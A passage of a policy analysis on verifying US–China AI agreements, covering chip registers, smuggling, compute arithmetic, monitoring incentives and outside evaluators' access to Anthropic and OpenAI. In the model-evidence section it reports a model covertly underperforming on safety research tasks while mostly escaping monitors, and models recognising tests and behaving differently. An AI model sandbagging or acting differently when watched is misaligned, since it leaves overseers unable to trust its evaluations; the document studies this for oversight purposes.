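| Security features inside AI chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Basic features are common, but verification needs new research and perhaps new chips | A state may not trust the chip's suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Technical and security problems |
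| Power meters and similar sensors | Sensors estimate the total work done, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | Could fit existing chips, but engineers still have to develop the sensors and analysis | Needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | Ready | Staff may lie successfully |
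| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use | Hard to prove the findings to others |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully, but that it will probably remain possible to get around the three hardware layers until much more research is done. For now, an agreement would depend on what people disclose and what intelligence agencies find. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project in a year, and those chances were independent, the three together would have a 66 percent chance. The chances might not be independent, because a small, loyal team could defeat all three methods at once. The combined chance would then be little better than 30 percent.

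The two groups also describe different amounts of work. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has recommended grants for this research, expects suitable monitoring technology to take one or two years, while Harack and colleagues estimate five. One or two years may be enough to build a prototype, but installing devices that both governments trust in every large data centre would probably take longer.

How much the devices have to show depends on the agreement. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an engineering proposal, argues that checking only a model's total training operations would not be enough between rivals. That is probably right for rules about what a model can do, which would require evaluating the model itself. An agreement to declare large training runs needs little more than the total, which is one reason to start with that kind of agreement.

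### Chips missing from the declaration

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI development without trusting each other. Their auditors watch the few factories that make AI chips, trace older chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and have almost all of those chips moved to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten.

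That leaves 1.5 percent unmonitored. The group calculates that a covert project with that 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. A hidden stock also becomes a smaller share of the total as factories add monitored chips. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million, or 0.25 percent.

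US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since 2022, are the closest real test of chip tracking, and the results are less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's, twice the share that Plan A would leave hidden.

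Counts of AI chips have already turned up gaps. Reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the rest went. In its model, Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with 25 percent as the middle estimate.

Smuggling shows what happens when one government tracks chips without the other's help. Under Plan A, China would help find the smuggled chips, but its government may not know where all of them are, because Chinese companies bought them on a grey market. If it did know, it could leave them out of its declaration, and American sales records would not show who had them.

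New chips are easier to control than old ones, and they soon provide most of the world's AI computing power. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's total grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, a register of new chips would cover about 60 percent of all AI computing power after one year and 85 percent after two, even if nobody traced any older chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025, also relies on tracking chips to enforce its limits on training, and would introduce the controls in stages.

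A register has to record individual chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world's stock from company accounts and press reports, and says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. That error is too large to show whether 1.5 percent of the chips are missing. Plants that handle plutonium in bulk have a similar problem with measurement error, but inspectors can number and count chips individually, as they can the cans in a plutonium store.

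### From missing chips to training runs

A share of the world's chips means little until one knows what the chips could do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers with little precision. In the more precise 16-bit arithmetic the speed is about half that, or 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of the rated speed. Ninety days are 7.8 million seconds, and 100,000 H100s would then perform

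100,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is about 60 percent of Grok 4's total. The same chips could do twice as much in 8-bit arithmetic, which leading developers now use widely for training.

Epoch AI estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. If the stock has since grown 2.6 times, it is now about 50 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. At those shares, the United States would have about 36 million H100-equivalents and China about 5 million. The table uses these rounded figures and 16-bit arithmetic.

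| Undeclared chips | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's stock | 75,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 390 days |
| Covert project in Plan A | 500,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 58 days |
| 1.5% of the American stock | 540,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 54 days |
| Chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 44 days |
| 20% of China's stock | 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 29 days |
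| 20% of the American stock | 7,200,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4 days |

With these figures, we can answer part of the question that Harack and colleagues left open. If verification covered only 80 percent of the hardware, either country could secretly exceed the declaration threshold within a month. An agreement to declare large runs would then be nearly worthless, even if monitoring of that 80 percent were perfect.

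If the United States and China each hid 1.5 percent of their chips, the United States would have seven times as many hidden chips as China. To hold the United States to 75,000 hidden chips, China would need to track 99.8 percent of the American stock. An agreement that set the same percentage for both sides would look equal but give China much less assurance, so a limit on the number of undeclared chips would be fairer.

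Plan A's conclusion that a hidden 1.5 percent would be tolerable for a decade is consistent with these numbers, because the two calculations concern different violations. In a month, 500,000 chips could exceed Grok 4's training run, but developers use most of their research computing power for experiments rather than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A secret project with 75,000 could train one large model, but it would have only about 4 percent of the computing power OpenAI was then using for its research and products. It would break the declaration agreement without overtaking anyone. Krass would have asked whether the violation was militarily significant, and under this agreement a single undeclared run might not be.

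### Faster algorithms and the tolerable gap

The number of chips that a state can safely leave unmonitored falls over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In an older Epoch AI estimate, cited on the reference page *Compute & Hardware*, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

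Suppose a government wants its rival's undeclared chips to need at least a year to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ operations today, much as American negotiators wanted a one-year breakout time from Iran. The rival could then have at most about 80,000 undeclared H100-equivalents today. If the computing power needed to train such a model halves every T months, the limit after t months is 80,000 ÷ 2^(t/T).

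| Years from now | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 44,000 | 28,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 7,400 | 1,250 | 100 |

After four years, the allowance would be 7,400 chips at the slowest rate, which inspectors might hope to find, and 100 at the fastest, which would fit in a single room. Baker and colleagues' methods are for projects with thousands of chips, but the allowance would fall below 1,000 after about two and a half years at the fastest rate and about four years at the middle one. Negotiators could not set a number in 2027 and leave it unchanged, as the naval powers did with their 35,000-ton limit.

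How much this matters depends on what a government fears. If it fears that a model of some fixed ability could help to build a weapon, its allowance shrinks as in the table. If it fears falling behind, the declared projects also matter. They benefit from better algorithms too, so a hidden project with 2 percent of the chips could catch up only by finding an algorithm that the others did not have.

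One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that somebody will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which limits on data centres would achieve little. Someone replied that Plan A seriously tries to slow such discoveries. Under the plan, the two governments would make AI more capable mainly by adding monitored chips, and would avoid relying on new algorithms that could leak to a secret project. Another reader thought that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, which would help the monitored projects most. Nobody knows which of them is right, and the decade that Plan A allows depends on the answer.

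Counting training operations also has a more immediate weakness. Daley notes that some models become more capable without new training by doing more computation when they answer a question. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Two stocks of chips that are equal in H100-equivalents may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do with a finished model. Daley still defends using training runs as a warning sign for the next few years, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of power, and can be noticed before the model exists.

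### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring could backfire because the records that prove compliance would also contain clues about other things. Even a series of brief reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data to estimate when the next model will be ready. The monitored state would also have to worry about what future AI systems might learn from records it had handed over years earlier.

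Daley expects this to produce a loop in which a state that fears such analysis restricts its data, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Critics in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. Better AI tools help the monitors find cheating but also let them infer more secrets.

The Coe–Vaynman model shows how better monitoring could undo a deal. With a 10 percent chance that arming succeeds in each period and a gain from cheating of 2, monitors needed at least a 9 percent chance of detecting cheating, and the deal survived as long as inspection improved their prospects in a conflict by no more than 0.82. Suppose the chip records give monitors a 15 percent chance of detection and an advantage of 0.6, so the deal holds. If better software then raises these figures to 30 percent and 0.9, detection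 is still above the minimum, but the monitors' advantage exceeds 0.82 and breaking the deal becomes worthwhile for them.

In this example, the monitored state could avoid the problem by sending less data, and its rival would still have more than 9 percent. Daley's loop is a serious danger only where providing the necessary assurance already takes close to the most exposure a state can accept. Rivals would also study satellite images of each other and read each other's job advertisements without any agreement, so only the extra information a treaty reveals counts against it. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk had the opposite effect to Daley's loop, since it let American inspectors identify a missile without seeing how it worked.

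As a remedy, Daley proposes what he calls filterability, the monitored state's ability to check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured information leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a determined government. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq suggests that this would be difficult, if American technicians really did hide antennas in equipment that Iraq could take apart.

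Demands for certainty could do as much damage as leaks. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon, another nuclear policy specialist, warned people working on AI verification against worst-case thinking. They argue that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, both within and between states, and expect the same for AI. Governments find it harder to set aside the worst scenarios when a technology seems more dangerous.

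The calculation above shows how easily worst-case assumptions multiply. It can start with a secret project that has 1.5 percent of China's chips, uses 16-bit arithmetic and runs for 90 days. A cautious analyst might instead assume 3 percent of the chips, 8-bit arithmetic and a full year. The analyst might also expect algorithms to improve over the next two years at the fastest rate in the range instead of the middle one. None of these assumptions is absurd, but together they make the project look more than 50 times as large. Opponents of a test ban did something similar when they combined the most favourable geology with a muffled explosion that nobody had yet carried out.

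Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. Such assumptions are sensible for engineers, who want a system that still works if they come true, but they would be a poor test for accepting a treaty, because hardly any arms control agreement of the past century would have passed. Still, pessimistic assumptions are sometimes right, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Daley suggests that experts from both sides agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who pays for the tests and publish the range of uncertainty. This would make it harder to raise a new technical objection each time an agreement came close, though it would not settle how much risk to accept.

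### A race without parity

Daley also gives the best reason to doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. By the 1970s neither superpower could attack the other without risking its own destruction, and more missiles would not have changed this. AI might be different. If the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system gained a lasting monopoly, it would have no reason to warn its rival, even though the rival would badly want to know.

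In the Coe–Vaynman model, no amount of monitoring was enough when the gain from cheating was 4 and arming succeeded in 30 percent of periods. A decisive lead in AI could be worth far more than that, and the leader's monitors would be watching for a training run that might take weeks.

The objection is strongest for the United States. It has most of the world's AI chips, and a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has only 7 percent of the computing power of the biggest American site. The missile freeze proposed in 1964 is an uncomfortable precedent, since it would have preserved an American lead and the Soviet Union refused it. This time the country in the lead might be the one to refuse. Plan A assumes that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind, and that the United States would accept one because alarming incidents had convinced it that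 it was losing control of the technology.

States have sometimes accepted unequal arms limits. Japan agreed to three battleships for every five American ones in 1922, and more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them while a few others keep theirs. These states thought the agreements better than a race they could not win or did not want to pay for. The state leading in AI can have reasons to accept limits too. It may doubt that its lead will last, fear that a rival in a hurry will build an AI system neither can control, or expect the rival to sabotage its data centres before it can finish its own system.

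So the objection holds only if leaders believe the advantage is both decisive and durable. Daley's agreement assumes they are unsure, which is roughly the condition under which Vaynman expects states to accept intrusive monitoring. But beliefs could change quickly, and a government that became confident of winning would probably leave openly, as Japan left the naval treaties. Better verification could ensure that the other side noticed the withdrawal but would not prevent it.

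The nuclear comparison is weaker in other ways. Governments owned the missiles, while private companies own most AI chips and would have their own secrets to protect. What 80,000 chips can do also changes from year to year, whereas the power of eight kilograms of plutonium stays roughly the same.

### How much assurance might be enough

The historical cases suggest several levels of assurance that governments might accept, depending on what they think a secret training run could do.

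| What a state wants to know | What it would need | Closest historical case | When it could have this |
|---|---|---|---|
| That its rival is not building an undeclared cluster of about a million chips | Satellites, power data and chip sales | Naval treaties and SALT I | Now |
| That undeclared chips would need at least a year for a run of 10²⁷ operations | A register of about 98.4% of Chinese and 99.8% of American chips, plus intelligence and whistleblowers | Iran agreement of 2015 | After both sides open their sales records and trace older chips |
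| That no declared data centre is carrying out an undeclared run | Monitoring devices at every large data centre and a trusted way to analyse the records | Resident inspectors under the INF Treaty | After perhaps one to five years of development, then installation |
| That nobody is training a dangerous model on a few hundred chips | Access to almost any building with computers | Biological weapons | No known method |

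The lowest level of verification would suit an agreement in which each government declares its largest data centres and training runs and relies on its own intelligence to check the other's declarations. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents would use around 1.6 gigawatts and, much like a battleship, take many months to build. The two states would accept that they might miss smaller runs. As in SALT I, the limit would cover what they can see, and competition would probably move to things they cannot, such as better algorithms or more computation after training.

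A binding duty to declare every run above 10²⁷ operations would need verification closer to that of the Iran agreement. The allowance of 80,000 undeclared chips is 1.6 percent of China's estimated stock, almost exactly the share that Plan A expects to remain hidden. It is 0.2 percent of the American stock, and no estimate suggests that trackers could keep the hidden share that low. China might still accept a larger hidden share of American chips, since a secret American run would change less when the United States is openly ahead. The parties would also have to lower the allowance every year or two.

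An agreement that restricts what declared chips may do requires monitoring inside data centres. The INF Treaty suggests that governments can begin carrying out such an agreement before every monitoring device works. The United States kept destroying missiles during the 21 months before its scanner at Votkinsk was in use, because small-scale Soviet cheating would not have mattered much. Two governments could start with a chip register, interviews and occasional visits, then add the devices later, provided that an early violation would not be decisive.

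If a few hundred chips were enough for a dangerous model, a state could commit a small violation in an ordinary building and finish before anyone noticed, which is the problem Mahley described for biological weapons. On the middle estimate of progress in algorithms, the allowance would fall to that level in about five years. Governments signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons without being able to check compliance because they thought the weapons had little military use, a reason they could not give for powerful AI.

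## What evidence about models would persuade companies and states

A limit on chips does not control what a company does with the chips it is allowed to keep, so companies and governments may also want promises about the models themselves. A developer could promise that a model lacks some dangerous ability, that it tested the model properly, or that it has moved computing power away from making models more capable. In late 2026, several AI companies are voluntarily letting outsiders examine claims like these, mostly on terms the companies set.

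### Why a model is harder to check than a chip

An inspector can put a numbered seal on a can of plutonium or a rack of chips and check later that the item is still there. An AI model is a file of numbers, and sealing one copy gives the inspector no information about other copies. A digital fingerprint can confirm that two files are identical, but it can't show that the company has no third file or that its staff use the version they handed over for testing. Inspectors at Votkinsk could identify a missile by the length of its second stage, but the size of a model's file does not show what the model can do.

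Evaluators therefore give a model tasks and see how well it does, which mostly establishes the minimum it can do. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, before its release. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities without harder tasks. From these tests and a little extra evidence from Anthropic, METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. But a treaty that banned models above some level of ability would need an upper bound.

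Scores also depend on how hard the model tries. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when they were framed as safety research and about 16 percent when they were framed as research to make models more capable. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitoring software mostly missed the behaviour.

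If an agreement had banned models that could complete more than 13 percent of such items, GPT-6 Astra would have passed or failed depending on how the tester described the task. OpenAI's finding shows that a score can fall by more than a third for reasons unrelated to ability, even when nobody at the company wants it to. A company could therefore report a misleadingly low score in good faith, whereas a state would have to muffle a nuclear test on purpose. The finding does not show that the model hides dangerous abilities, because OpenAI was not testing for those.

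How persuasive a test is also depends on what the testers can see. Until recently, outside testers usually got access to a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst failures could happen while the developer is using the model internally. The danger also depends on the developer's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

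The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks that the science is not yet advanced enough to support current talk of verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, know what to measure, even if the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms of plutonium may be too high.

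### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

The best recent example of an outsider judging such evidence concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). One part covers misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as its models recognising tests more often than it believed.

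Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

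For verification, doubt about the methods matters more than agreement about the risk. If Anthropic's methods might have produced a low estimate even if the risk were high, that estimate is weak evidence, as a clean inspection in Iraq was after Kamil's defection showed that inspectors had missed weapons work. A low estimate will also become less reassuring as models become more capable.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions. However, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival company that relied on the public version would have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

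METR had more access when it assessed Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company, conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

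Both reviews appeared more than three months after the date they covered. A large training run can take about that long, so Anthropic could have finished its next model before outsiders had judged the previous ones.

METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. This gives a rough idea of how well insiders could check a promise to slow down. With errors that large, METR might just be able to confirm that a company had halved its pace, but not that it had slowed by a quarter. It also based the estimate on about a year of results, so a slowdown would take months to show. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so another company would largely have to take METR's word for the result.

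### What access companies allow

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. A month later, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms, using the companies' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

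| Assessor and host | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff on site, with access close to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
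| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); a test of its monitors is planned | METR publishes independently; OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a few models, their raw written reasoning and selected internal tests | Public report on released models only; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version |
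| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers study the inner workings of models to help monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues these agreements fall short of that. In December, Apollo said OpenAI's limits might prevent it from determining whether models could work against their users, or whether the safeguards would detect this, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

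Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule gives OpenAI some influence over which answers the public hears. That matters because staff interviews are one of the few ways to check on AI companies without new technology.

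Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, and METR takes no payment for such work. The objection about authority is harder to answer, since no agreement with a rival obliges Anthropic to keep giving METR access.

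In other arrangements, money complicates the evaluator's independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. At OpenAI, Goodfire's independence rests partly on its reported rejection of a buyout offer of more than $5 billion.

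### How this compares with arms inspection

The METR staff at Anthropic can see far more than the American inspectors who watched the exits at Votkinsk could. But those inspectors worked for the rival government, had a treaty right to stay, and only had to determine which missiles were leaving. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and is trying to answer a much broader question, and Anthropic's rivals receive only what METR publishes.

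Redaction is managed access applied to a report instead of a building. Operators of a chemical plant can cover equipment, but inspectors still see enough to reach a conclusion and report it to an organisation in which other governments have a vote. When Anthropic redacts evidence, METR has already seen it, so METR's judgement doesn't suffer, but readers can't use that evidence to check the judgement. This may be acceptable to readers who trust METR, but it would hardly satisfy a government that suspected METR of being too close to Anthropic.

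The failed biological weapons protocol is a closer precedent for AI agreements than the INF Treaty, because its inspectors would also have had to judge what equipment was for while companies tried to protect their secrets. The United States rejected that protocol without trying inspections first. Anthropic and OpenAI are now running trials of their own, which should show how much outsiders can learn without exposing trade secrets. But the hosts volunteered, as they did in the biological trials, so success would be weak evidence that inspectors could catch a company determined to cheat.

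### Published accounts of computing power

A company that promised to slow down could show how it uses its computing power, which is easier to measure than the pace of its progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a detailed method in November. An earlier United Nations brief listed the allocation of computing power among the things outsiders could verify now or soon.

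Under one proposal, each company would log all its computing jobs. For a research job, the log would record the chips used, the time, the person responsible, and the code and data. The company would convert its use of different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to separate research that makes models more capable from everything else. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An outside auditor would check the accounts.

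In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that is not slowing down spends 66 percent of its computing power on capability research. A company that is slowing down spends 20 percent on capability research and 51 percent on serving customers.

The random sample would be a fairly strong check. If 5 percent of the computing power in the supposedly harmless projects went to capability research, 30 picks would have a 79 percent chance of including some of it. The auditor would still have to recognise it, possibly from a misleading description.

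Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown. A company might use chips missing from its accounts or classify capability research as something else. The logs would also contain no transcripts of work for customers who ask AI companies not to keep their data, which makes that work an obvious place to hide research. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

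A rival could act on accounts with a 6 percent error if the promised cut were much larger than the error. Suppose the figure means 6 percent of all the company's computing power. A company that declared a cut in capability research from 66 percent to 20 might really be using 26 percent, and a rival could still reasonably believe that it had slowed down. If the company had promised to cut only from 66 percent to 60, the error could be as large as the whole cut.

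The hidden amount could still be large. Six percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI, would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to complete more than half of Grok 4's training run in 90 days.

Growth is a more serious problem than error. If the slowing company's stock of computing power grew to 2.6 times its original size in a year, as the world's recently did, 20 percent of the new stock would equal 52 percent of the original. That is only about a fifth less than the company used for capability research before it slowed. If it also used a hidden 6 percent of the new stock, it would be doing slightly more such research than before. Rivals would therefore need a limit on the amount of computing power as well as the share.

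Companies and states would also need to agree on definitions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that ambiguities in how compute is counted can create loopholes in laws that depend on it. A complete ban would avoid some of this difficulty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing ones. Because the pause would ban all such work, as the INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, auditors would not have to separate permitted research from forbidden research. IFP, a Washington think tank, prefers to move resources away from specific kinds of automated AI research, and only after a risk threshold has been crossed. This would burden companies less,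 but auditors would have to draw finer distinctions.

False accounts would also need a penalty. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the accounts first in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and later in financial disclosures or regulation with real liability. They expect executives who faced penalties to check their own companies more carefully. The plan could still fail if executives lied or staff hid projects from them.

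### What company leaders want from their rivals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out terms for slowing down in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage quoted by Gyges, he asked every leading AI company to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

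Anthropic has been less willing to commit to slowing down alone. The third version of its safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic has much more influence on industry standards when it is at the frontier. A company that believes this would want evidence about the models its rivals are training now, because their released models could be months behind those.

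Companies sometimes slow down without asking anything of their rivals. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. A company can reverse such a delay at any time, so it risks much less than it would by making a lasting promise.

The public agreements of 2026 require little. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, with no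 deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories gave up so little that they hardly needed assurance about one another. They would need much more assurance before agreeing to slow down while Google and Meta remained free to continue.

### Evidence for a rival, a home government and a foreign state

No company or government has published a full list of the evidence it would require, so the table is mostly inference. Its last column gives the basis for each row.

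| Who must rely on the promise | Evidence it would plausibly need | What exists in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company | Audited accounts every few weeks, in amounts as well as shares, and trusted assessors inside every major competitor | Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI, with different access | Amodei asked for the assessors; the accounts and their frequency are inference |
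| Home government | Unredacted findings, its own expert testers, and power to question staff and punish false statements | Voluntary assessments whose published evidence companies can redact | Inference from bank supervision and proposals for legal liability |
| Foreign state | Chip counts and data-centre monitoring first, then model tests by inspectors it had helped to choose | Tests of released models without the developer's help | Inference from the INF Treaty and Iraq |

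A company mainly needs to know that its competitor has not gained a decisive lead. It could tolerate small violations and a fairly large margin of error, provided that it learned of a big shift in computing power within weeks. One assessor working inside several companies could tell each of them, without revealing the others' methods, whether the others were keeping the agreement. METR has already done similar work for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. But a shared assessor would hold every company's secrets, and a single leak could end the arrangement.

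A company's home government has less reason to accept redactions, since it can protect secrets by law, but it is short of expertise. Even legal access to every record would not give it the upper bound on a model's abilities that METR could not establish, or a reliable way to tell whether a model was performing as well as it could. It could require a margin of safety, for example by restricting models well before tests showed they were dangerous.

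A foreign state can test any model that a company releases. In 2025, METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But a secret programme would probably keep its best models for internal use. Even Transluce, which will see at least one of OpenAI's internal models, cannot publish results about it.

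Foreign inspectors would need to work inside the company with access like an employee's, which might teach them how to build the model. After UNSCOM, a host would also have reason to suspect them of gathering intelligence. An American company could hardly give Chinese officials the access that Anthropic gives METR, and China would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit's report with much of the key evidence removed. The two governments would probably have to base a binding agreement on chips and training runs and use model tests as supporting evidence, at least until both could trust software that examined a model and revealed only the result.
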